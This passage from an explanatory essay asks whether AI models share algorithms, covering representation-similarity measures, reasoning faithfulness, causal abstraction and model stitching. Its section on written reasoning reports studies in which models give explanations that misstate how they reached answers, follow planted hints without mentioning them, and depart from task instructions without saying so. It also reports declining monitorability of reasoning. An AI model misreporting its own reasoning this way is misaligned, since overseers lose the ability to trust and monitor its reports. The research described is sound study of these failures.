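where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from scale. Because each table has n rows and n columns, CKA can compare networks of different widths. It also passes a basic test. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), when researchers train the same architecture from two random starting points, CKA reliably matches each layer with its counterpart, and several other measures do not.

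Rotating a network's vectors, or making them all longer by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but other harmless changes can alter it. Suppose a network represents four inputs as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another network's vectors are the same except that the second number is ten times as large. The next layer could undo the difference by dividing the second number by ten, but CKA is 0.71 instead of 1.

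CKA can also be high when networks differ in the part of their representations that determines their answers. For example, two networks might answer yes-or-no questions using vectors in which the first number represents whether the question is long and the second determines the answer, with 1 for yes and −1 for no.

| Question | Correct answer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | yes | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
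| Long | no | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Short | yes | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| Short | no | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

Network A answers every question correctly, and network B gets every short question wrong. Yet their centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar their internal representations are, is 0.9999, because question length dominates both sets of vectors.

Even unrelated representations score above zero by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance score rises with the width of the networks relative to the number of inputs. If each vector consists of d independent random numbers, the expected CKA over n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 numbers per vector, that is 0.5 for 1,000 inputs and 0.83 for 200. The effect is smaller in real networks, whose activity varies mostly along relatively few directions,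 but it still makes wider networks look more alike.

Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one model's inputs, so that they compare its vector for one picture with the other model's vector for a different picture. They repeat this many times and count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffled inputs usually produce.

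Another precaution is to use many inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA became stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

### Are representations converging?

The best-known claim about similar representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. The paper proposes that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things.

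Their main measure of similarity is mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k other inputs with the most similar vectors in each model. They then calculate the share of inputs that the two lists have in common, and average it over all inputs. If two lists of ten have two inputs in common, the share is 0.2.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs that each model represented most similarly, then compared the lists. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists matched those of the vision models. The scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that two lists of ten shared an average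 of 1.6 members. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models' internal representations converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. If the first reason is right, networks that learn only one simple task should have room to differ. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes networks that learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. Some represented it in a way that resembled Hamiltonian mechanics and others in a way that resembled Lagrangian mechanics, which is a different formulation of the same physics. Both kinds of network made accurate predictions.

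Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why models of text and pictures might converge. It concerns an idealised world made up of separate events. A model that learns which observations tend to occur close together does best if the dot product of their vectors equals, apart from a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If two events each have a probability of 10%, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance, so if they actually occur together 4% of the time, their pointwise mutual information is log 4. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so the best representation of the pictures has the same dot products as the best representation of the captions.

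Real pictures and captions don't match one to one. A picture has many possible captions, and no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. The argument also covers only what models represent, not how they use it, so two models with the same representations can still reason differently.

Later studies have narrowed the claim. Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and how well the language model predicted text fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

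*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that these two measures differ in two ways at once, since mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts how many links two models share. This number also tended to rise with the models' capability, even after correction, but the trend faded when the lengths of the shared links had to match closely as well. So models seem to converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

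Even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of only 1,024 pictures, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models did not show this drop. Agreement between text and pictures also stayed stable when the lists of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering 1% of it. So vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Better language models had tended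 to match vision models more closely, but this trend levelled off among recent models.

Others question what the models are supposed to be converging towards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations share structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, but representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution isn't a representation.

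*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. Suppose part of a network responds to cats and also to small dogs at dusk. It might represent "cat" and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "cat or small dog at dusk" and make none. Measures based on which inputs produce which activity can't distinguish these two cases. So even if two networks have very similar patterns of activity, we may not know what either pattern represents. The paper suggests studying representations more actively, through the tasks they serve.

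### Sixteen models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 16 models 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded each model's activity at the last token of the question, just before it began to answer. The main analysis covers all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models, which have between 1.5 and 14 billion weights.

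| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 solved | 0.830 |
| Problems to which a pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems to which a pair gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Earlier layers | 0.875 |
| Later layers | 0.274 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 |

Two models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed, and on problems where the two disagreed. Usama and Chang conclude that language models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of reasoning about them. Similarity was also higher on hard problems than on easy ones when measured by mutual nearest neighbours (0.645 and 0.584), between two models of about 70 billion weights (0.901 and 0.839), and among four models without instruction training (0.962 and 0.827).

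Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. But they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and even tiny networks can add in more than one way.

In the last two rows of the table, untrained networks, which have random weights and can't reason about anything, scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. A CKA between 0.8 and 0.9 could therefore come from the general design of transformers, and is hardly more likely for models that share an algorithm than for models that have learned nothing.

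Oddly, the same trained models scored 0.612 on all the problems but at least 0.830 on both the hard and the easy ones. The choice of layers or the number of problems may explain this. The hard group contained 201 problems and the easy group 224. Unrelated random vectors of 2,000 numbers would have an expected CKA of about 0.91 with 200 problems but only 0.71 with all 800.

The number of problems can't explain the overall gap between hard and easy problems, because the two groups were almost the same size. In the models without instruction training, the hard group was larger, which should have lowered its score. But within a single subject the groups were much smaller and may have been unequal. If most mathematics problems were hard for these models and most science questions were easy, the smallest groups would be easy mathematics and hard science. Their small size would inflate their scores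 the most, and they did have the higher scores in their subjects. Both the gap in science and the exception for mathematics could therefore be partly due to group size.

The mixture of subjects may also have contributed to the overall gap in CKA between hard and easy problems. The gap was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 in commonsense and −0.122 in mathematics. These average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all subjects are combined. Any two models probably both represent mathematics problems as more similar to each other than to science questions. A group of problems with a more even mixture of subjects could therefore have a higher CKA even if difficulty made no difference.

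Usama and Chang's explanation is that models spread their attention more widely over hard questions, which makes their representations less distinctive. In the six models they checked, attention was more diffuse on problems that fewer models solved, with an average correlation of −0.43. They note that this doesn't establish a cause. Longer questions, for example, might be harder and also give a model more words to attend to.

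The contrast between earlier and later layers is also hard to interpret. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier, called a probe, could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They call the fall from 0.875 to 0.274 a "generation gap", but they made their recordings before the models generated anything. The later layers also help predict the next token, and these models have different sets of tokens, so those layers could differ even if the reasoning were the same. In another analysis, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

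They also tested whether models share information about their own correctness by training a probe on one model's activity and using it to predict whether another model would be right. The probe's predictions were correct 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9% of the time, so the probe beat simple guessing by only about three percentage points.

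When Usama and Chang removed the directions in the models' activity that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. They concluded that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, the 1.5% comes from only five problems, the ones that all 14 models solved. In a larger test on problems that at least ten models solved, 5.5% of answers changed. The probe also barely beat guessing, so it may have found very little shared information for the models to use.

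The main warning still holds. A high CKA between two language models is not good evidence that they reason alike, because untrained networks can score just as high, and so can models that give different answers. Two models that disagree on a problem can't be computing the same function, yet the average CKA on problems where a pair disagreed was 0.951.

But the models may still reason alike. CKA can be low for networks that differ only by a change the next layer could undo, and two models may disagree because one carries out a shared method less accurately. We also can't rely on the claims that similarity collapses in later layers or that mathematics is a special case until someone repeats the comparisons with many more problems, equal groups and a correction for chance.

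## Do matching written explanations show matching reasoning?

Matching written steps show that two models reason alike only if those steps are the ones that produced the answers. Comparing written reasoning seems much simpler than comparing internal activity, which requires access to the models' weights and produces scores that are hard to interpret. Many current models write out steps before they answer, and almost any chatbot will explain an answer if asked.

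### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, arriving at roughly 92. The other finds the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

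When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which didn't require its explanations to match its own method.

A second model that really carried the 1 could give the same explanation word for word. The table includes the real model and two invented ones.

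| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Written explanation | carry the 1 | carry the 1 | add 60 to 36, then take away 1 |
| Internal method | estimate plus last digit | carrying | carrying |

Claude and B write the same steps but compute differently. B and C compute the same answer in the same way, but their written steps differ. If a fourth model matched B in both explanation and method, a reader who saw only the text could not tell whether Claude or the fourth model computed the answer as B does.

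Mistakes might help show which method a model used. A model that forgets to carry gets 85, which is ten too low, and it can make this mistake only when the last digits add up to ten or more. A model that estimates the sum poorly could be ten too low or ten too high, even when there is nothing to carry, as in 32 + 51.

Claude wrote its explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce that answer. But when a model writes steps before its answer, it processes them as input when it writes the rest, so they may be part of the computation, though they may also have little effect on it.

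### The same answer with different written steps

Models' written reasoning often differs enough to identify which model wrote it. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) compared 12 open models on mathematics, science and coding. The researchers had a language model read the written reasoning of two models at a time and describe how they differed. Using those descriptions, their method could tell which of the two had written the reasoning for a particular problem 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

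A habit such as restating the question could identify a model without affecting how it solves the problem. But some of the differences seem to matter. Smaller Qwen3 models' accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by 3.3% to 5.7% when the researchers made them reason more in the style of the largest one.

Traces from a single model can also differ. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares the steps that a model writes when it answers the same question in two languages. In all 21 language pairs, the final answers sometimes agreed even though the steps or their order differed. This also happened between two traces in English. A difference between two models' traces is therefore weak evidence of different reasoning unless it is larger than the usual difference between two traces from one model.

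In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o both departed from their task instructions. In its traces, Claude usually assessed whether the material was safe, while GPT-4o discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure. From this difference, the paper concludes that different "reasoning mechanisms" produced the same behaviour. The traces are consistent with that, but the two models could also have departed from the instructions for the same reason and written about it differently.

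### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Since they usually can't observe that process directly, they plant something that they know will affect the answer:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor would choose it.
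3. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether models' written reasoning mentions the hints that change their answers, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer in that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Two models could therefore write the same textbook argument for option C even if different things determined their answers, with one choosing C without any hint and the other switching to C because of a hint attributed to a professor.

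Young repeated the test on 12 open models from nine families, using 498 questions. The share of influential hints that a model mentioned ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in the reasoning before the answer, but only about 28.6% of the time in the answer itself. Someone who compares only the explanations that users normally see could miss most of these influences.

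The exact percentages are not very reliable. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that faithfulness is not an objective property that one number can capture. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other researchers repeated the test on thirty models in 2026 and could not reproduce the figure for DeepSeek-R1. Their result was close to the original when Claude 3 Opus judged the traces, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same traces as much more faithful. They also found that every model still followed some wrong hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so comparatively often and rarely mentioned it, though the researchers could see only summaries of these models' reasoning.

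Failing to mention a hint may also be a less serious fault than the test suggests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that, in some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints more often when given more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings. An earlier version of the paper points out that a network computes many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account has to leave something out. This supports treating written reasoning as a partial description, but two partial descriptions can match even if the processes behind them differ in what both leave out.

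The problem also appears without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments is wrong, and a general tendency to answer "yes" may explain both answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason in writing contradicted themselves this way less often, but still did so.

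### When a model needs to write

Most of these hints are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can pick A without writing out any reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of written reasoning as a scratchpad that helps with long calculations and plans, rather than as a report of everything the model did to reach its answer. On this view, the text should be most informative when a model can't solve the problem without it.

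To test this, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used mathematics problems too hard for the models, together with clues of varying difficulty, some giving the answer directly and others requiring a calculation. METR counted a trace as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, only three plausibly failed this standard. The standard is looser than the one in Chen's test. For example, if a clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adds 7, the trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up.

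In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. When a simple hint pointed to a wrong option, models chose that option without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. For hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. One of these harder hints told the model to number the letters from A = 0 and take the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2, which stands for option C.

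Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on both the model and the problem. Dhoot and Hao compared each model's accuracy when it could write out its reasoning with its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed to write to solve problems like finding the remainder when 381 × 350 is divided by 4, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. If one of these two and a weaker model wrote out the same multiplication, the weaker model would probably depend on what it wrote, while the stronger one might not.

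Even the two stronger models might use different methods. One could multiply the numbers to get 133,350 and then find the remainder, which is 2. The other could first find each number's remainder, 1 and 2, and then multiply those.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that one model can also use its writing differently on different problems. They trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' internal activity. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the models once a probe predicted the answer with high confidence shortened the text by up to 80% with little effect on accuracy. On hard science questions the reduction was at most 30%, which suggests that more of the writing was useful there.

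A more direct way to test whether written steps matter is to change them. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answers varied widely between tasks. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave one model's reasoning to other models after removing any stated answer. In a test of five models on 100 medical calculations, sharing reasoning raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%.

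Some of that new agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B was right 43% of the time with its own reasoning but 24% of the time with reasoning from a much weaker model. So the text strongly influenced the answers, and models given the same text agreed more whether or not they would have reasoned that way themselves. Even with the final answer removed, the text may also leave only one step of a calculation to finish, which would make agreement easy.

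If two models write the same steps, and changing a step changes both models' later steps and answers in the same way, they probably share an algorithm at the level of those steps. They could still get from one step to the next differently. For example, both might write "6 + 9 = 15" and use it in later steps, while one retrieves the sum from memory and the other calculates it.

This kind of evidence may become harder to obtain. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

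### Right answers from unintended rules

Stated rules can reveal differences that don't show in correct answers. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three models for both the resulting grid and the rule, then judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended.

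In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle of a row, and OpenAI's o3 stated that rule. The models received each colour as a number, and Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same rule as Claude, and both models produced the right grid. If the row is 2, 5, 7, the intended rule and the sorting rule both return 5. If it is 7, 2, 5, the intended rule returns 2 but the sorting rule still returns 5.

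| | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models' figures come from tests in which they received the grids as numbers and could run Python code. People saw pictures, and might have used similar shortcuts if they had been given colour codes to sort. People's rules were also missing or impossible to classify for about 19% of their correct grids. The true difference between people and models is therefore uncertain.

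Claude and Gemini described the same unintended rule. This is better evidence of similar reasoning than if both had described the intended rule, because two models are less likely to arrive at such an odd rule independently. But both received the same colour codes and could use Python, which makes it easy to count and sort numbers, and that may be enough to explain the match.

Beger and colleagues checked whether the grids followed the stated rules and found that they did in over 90% of the cases examined. A match shows that the grid is consistent with the rule, but not that the model used the rule to produce it. For the row 2, 5, 7, a model could pick the middle number, then state the sorting rule, and still pass the check.

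The rules each model stated also varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and its rule fell into the same category (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only about 55% of the cases they could compare. Some of this variation may come from the judging, since two people classifying the same rule agreed 84.8% of the time. Even so, a single run of each model cannot establish that two models use different rules, because one model may state different rules on different runs.

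Two models could also recognise the same rule but give different answers because they make different mistakes in applying it. When given the puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations of newer models as they worked on 1,600 puzzles of the same kind. The representations grouped puzzles mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring or removing objects, rather than by the designers' concepts, such as "inside and outside". Two models could both write "recolour the objects inside the box" while their internal activity mostly reflected the recolouring. They might still have used the box, since the largest pattern in a model's activity need not be the one that determines its answer.

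### Learning to write like another model

Distillation on written reasoning makes matching text even weaker evidence of matching reasoning, because it trains the student model to predict each token its teacher wrote, regardless of the computation behind the text.

Suppose a teacher model can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, but was trained to show its work. It writes that 6 and 9 make 15, that the 1 carries, and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9. A small student model can learn to produce each of these lines from the ones before it. The two models may then write identical text, although the student needs the lines to find the answer and the teacher doesn't. Asking both models for only the answer would reveal the difference, because the teacher would still get the sum right and the student might not.

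Even without distillation, two models may both learn to describe carrying from schoolbooks and websites, whatever they do when they add.

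## Which internal tests can show that two systems share an algorithm?

Two models may both describe carrying the 1 when adding numbers, even if only one of them does it. To check, researchers can change an intermediate result inside each model and see whether its answer changes as it would if the model were carrying. Causal abstraction, the most demanding test they have for matching a network to an algorithm, works this way.

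### Swapping an intermediate result

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, so that the sum s = a + b exists somewhere inside it before c comes in. The test has three stages:

1. Write out the candidate algorithm with its intermediate values, here s = a + b and then s + c.
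2. Choose a place in the network that might hold s, such as a group of neurons in a middle layer.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy the activity at that place from the second run into the first, and compare the new output with what the algorithm gives when s changes in the same way.

An algorithm can add three numbers by first computing s, the sum of the first two, and then adding the third. For the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), s is 9. Replacing s in the first run with this 9 changes the algorithm's answer to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network uses the same algorithm, the corresponding swap inside the network should also change its answer to 12. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's answers match the algorithm's output.

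One successful swap proves little. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the answer. A place that held b + c would pass too. The input (2, 5, 9) is a better choice for the second run:

| What the place holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
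| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| a only | 9 | 7 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs, and to pass a similar test for the place that holds c. The last row shows the advantage of swapping over using a probe, which only predicts a quantity from a network's activity. A probe might find a + b in a place that has no effect on the answer, but a swap there would reveal this by leaving the output at 6.

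The method can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer, such as (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), because only a network that uses the first has an internal part that behaves like a + b.

If two networks both pass the test for (a + b) + c, they share that algorithm at the level of detail we wrote it in. They may still compute a + b in different ways, for example by adding angles or by looking up the sum in a stored table. To compare those steps, we would have to write a more detailed algorithm and test both networks against it.

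Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two models that classified the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". The candidate algorithm compared matching phrases and then combined the results. A model based on BERT partly followed this algorithm, while a BiLSTM, an older type of network, showed no sign of it. But the BERT model scored 88.5% on new sentences and the BiLSTM scored 46.3%, so their answers alone would have shown that they differed.

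Networks often spread a quantity over many neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the method to such cases. In the procedure that *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines, researchers convert the activity into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. In practice, a training process searches for coordinates where the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The extension makes the method much more widely usable, but the search can also produce a match that gives little information about the network.

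### Joining two networks

Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm, and for most of what language models do, nobody has one. Researchers can instead exchange parts between two models and see whether the parts still work. The usual version, model stitching, goes as follows:

1. Take the early layers of model A (the sender) and the later layers of model B (the receiver).
2. Put a simple trainable layer, the stitch, between them.
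3. Train the stitch on the task while keeping the weights of both models fixed.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combination with that of model B.

If a model that combines A's early layers with B's later layers does at least as well as B, researchers call A and B compatible at the layer where they are joined. Many have taken this to mean that the two models capture similar information, since B's later layers seem able to use what A's early layers provide.

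Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they solve a task in different ways. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit, so that a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the background colour. They trained one network to use colour and another to use shape. When they stitched the colour network into the shape network, the combination was more accurate than the shape network alone at every layer they tried.

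A colour network might still pass on some information about shape that it doesn't use itself. Smith and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with plain coloured images without digits, and with a receiver that had learned only from grey digits. The combined network sorted the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits.

They also got high accuracy without a sender. They generated one random vector for each class, added small random variations, and fed the results through a stitch into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the later layers, accuracy reached 100%, compared with the network's 76.1% on real photographs. In another test, they joined almost all of an ImageNet network to the final layer of a network that recognises birdsong. The combination scored 88.4% on ten kinds of photograph, compared with the birdsong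 network's 78.0% on birdsong.

These stitches succeed because the sender's vectors already form a separate cluster for each class. The stitch only has to learn to map each cluster to one of the receiver's clusters, such as red images to the cluster for 0 and green images to the cluster for 1. In line with this, accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues made the random clusters less distinct.

Stitching can't be good evidence that two networks capture the same information, because it counts random noise as compatible with a trained network. This problem remains even if, as a defender of stitching could say, neither kind of experiment is a fair test. The experiments with plain colours, noise and birdsong train the stitch on a different task from the receiver's, which researchers don't normally do. In normal use, where both models do the same task, information about shape could have leaked through.

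Failed stitches are also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues could stitch an ordinary ImageNet network into one that had learned to rely more on shape, but not the other way round. Stitching the shape-based network into the ordinary one gave at most 49.2% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network alone. They think this is probably because the shape-based network was less accurate to begin with. In other cases, training may have failed to find a stitch that would have worked.

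*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the misleading results to stitching's failure to account for what each model ignores, such as colour in the shape network. It proposes a stricter method, which trains the stitch so that the combined model imitates the receiver's activity in every layer from the join to the second-to-last. Training only for the right outputs would let the stitch exploit quirks of the receiver, while requiring an exact match at the join would be too strict, because some of the activity there has no effect on later layers.

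Even a stitch that succeeds for the right reason is little evidence of how the steps before it work. Suppose two networks add three numbers, and we join them just after each has computed a + b. The receiver can use the sender's a + b however the sender computed it. Success would show that both networks compute this intermediate value and use it. That is more than matching answers would show, but it doesn't establish that the networks share an algorithm.

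### Exchanging single features

Researchers can also move one feature at a time. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) did this between languages within a single model in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave five small language models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept the problems that a model solved in all six languages.

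The researchers identified features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This one used at most 128 features at a time, out of about 8,000 to 12,000. When a feature was active for the same problem in German and in Chinese, for example, they put its value from one run into the other and measured how much the model's prediction of the next token changed. If the feature does the same job in both languages, swapping its value should change the prediction very little.

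They compared an ordinary dictionary with one that they had trained to describe the same problem similarly in every language. The second dictionary raised CKA, the measure of how similarly two sets of vectors are arranged, at nearly every layer. It did not reliably make the features easier to exchange:

| Model | Rise in CKA | Layers where swaps became less disruptive, per feature |
|---|---|---|
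| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Swaps became more disruptive at most of Llama's layers, even though Llama had the largest rise in CKA. Someone looking only at CKA would have expected the swaps to become less disruptive.

The swapped values do carry information about the problem, since in 12 of 14 comparisons a value from the same problem in another language disrupted the model less than a value from a different problem. But the features that the languages shared most consistently concerned the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer, rather than the calculation. A swap may also disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the calculation, for example because a value from a Chinese run pushes it towards Chinese wording. The experiment is therefore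 better evidence of what CKA can miss than of whether these models reason alike in different languages.

Exchanging features between two models would be harder, because each model has its own dictionary of features. Researchers would first have to decide which features correspond. If the matching procedure were flexible enough, it could make the exchange succeed for the same reason that stitching succeeded with noise.

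### Comparing algorithms that nobody has identified

Congruity, the test that Sun and Toneva applied to the GPT-2 and Pythia models, needs neither a candidate algorithm nor an exchange of parts. They start from the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can't list every such network, so they make a sample:

1. Find components of each model that don't matter for the task, such as attention heads outside its circuit.
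2. Change those components in various ways. Each change gives a variant of the model that should still use the same algorithm.
3. Take two variants of model A and one of model B. Score 1 if the first variant of A is at least as close to the other variant of A as to the variant of B, and 0 if not. "Close" means that a linear transformation can turn one variant's representations into the other's with little error.
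4. Do the same with two variants of B and one of A.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for n rounds and add up the scores to get a total, S.

The result is

congruity = 1 − |S/n − 1|.

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so the average score per round, S/n, and congruity are both about 1. If each model's variants are always closer to one another, S/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If they are closer 75% of the time, congruity is 0.5.

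Sun and Toneva first tested the procedure on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods for it. Four sort the list and then check, for example, whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, and one of these replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. With three numbers, (3, 1, 2) becomes (2, 0, 1), which has no duplicates, while (1, 2, 2) becomes (0, 1, 1), which repeats 1.

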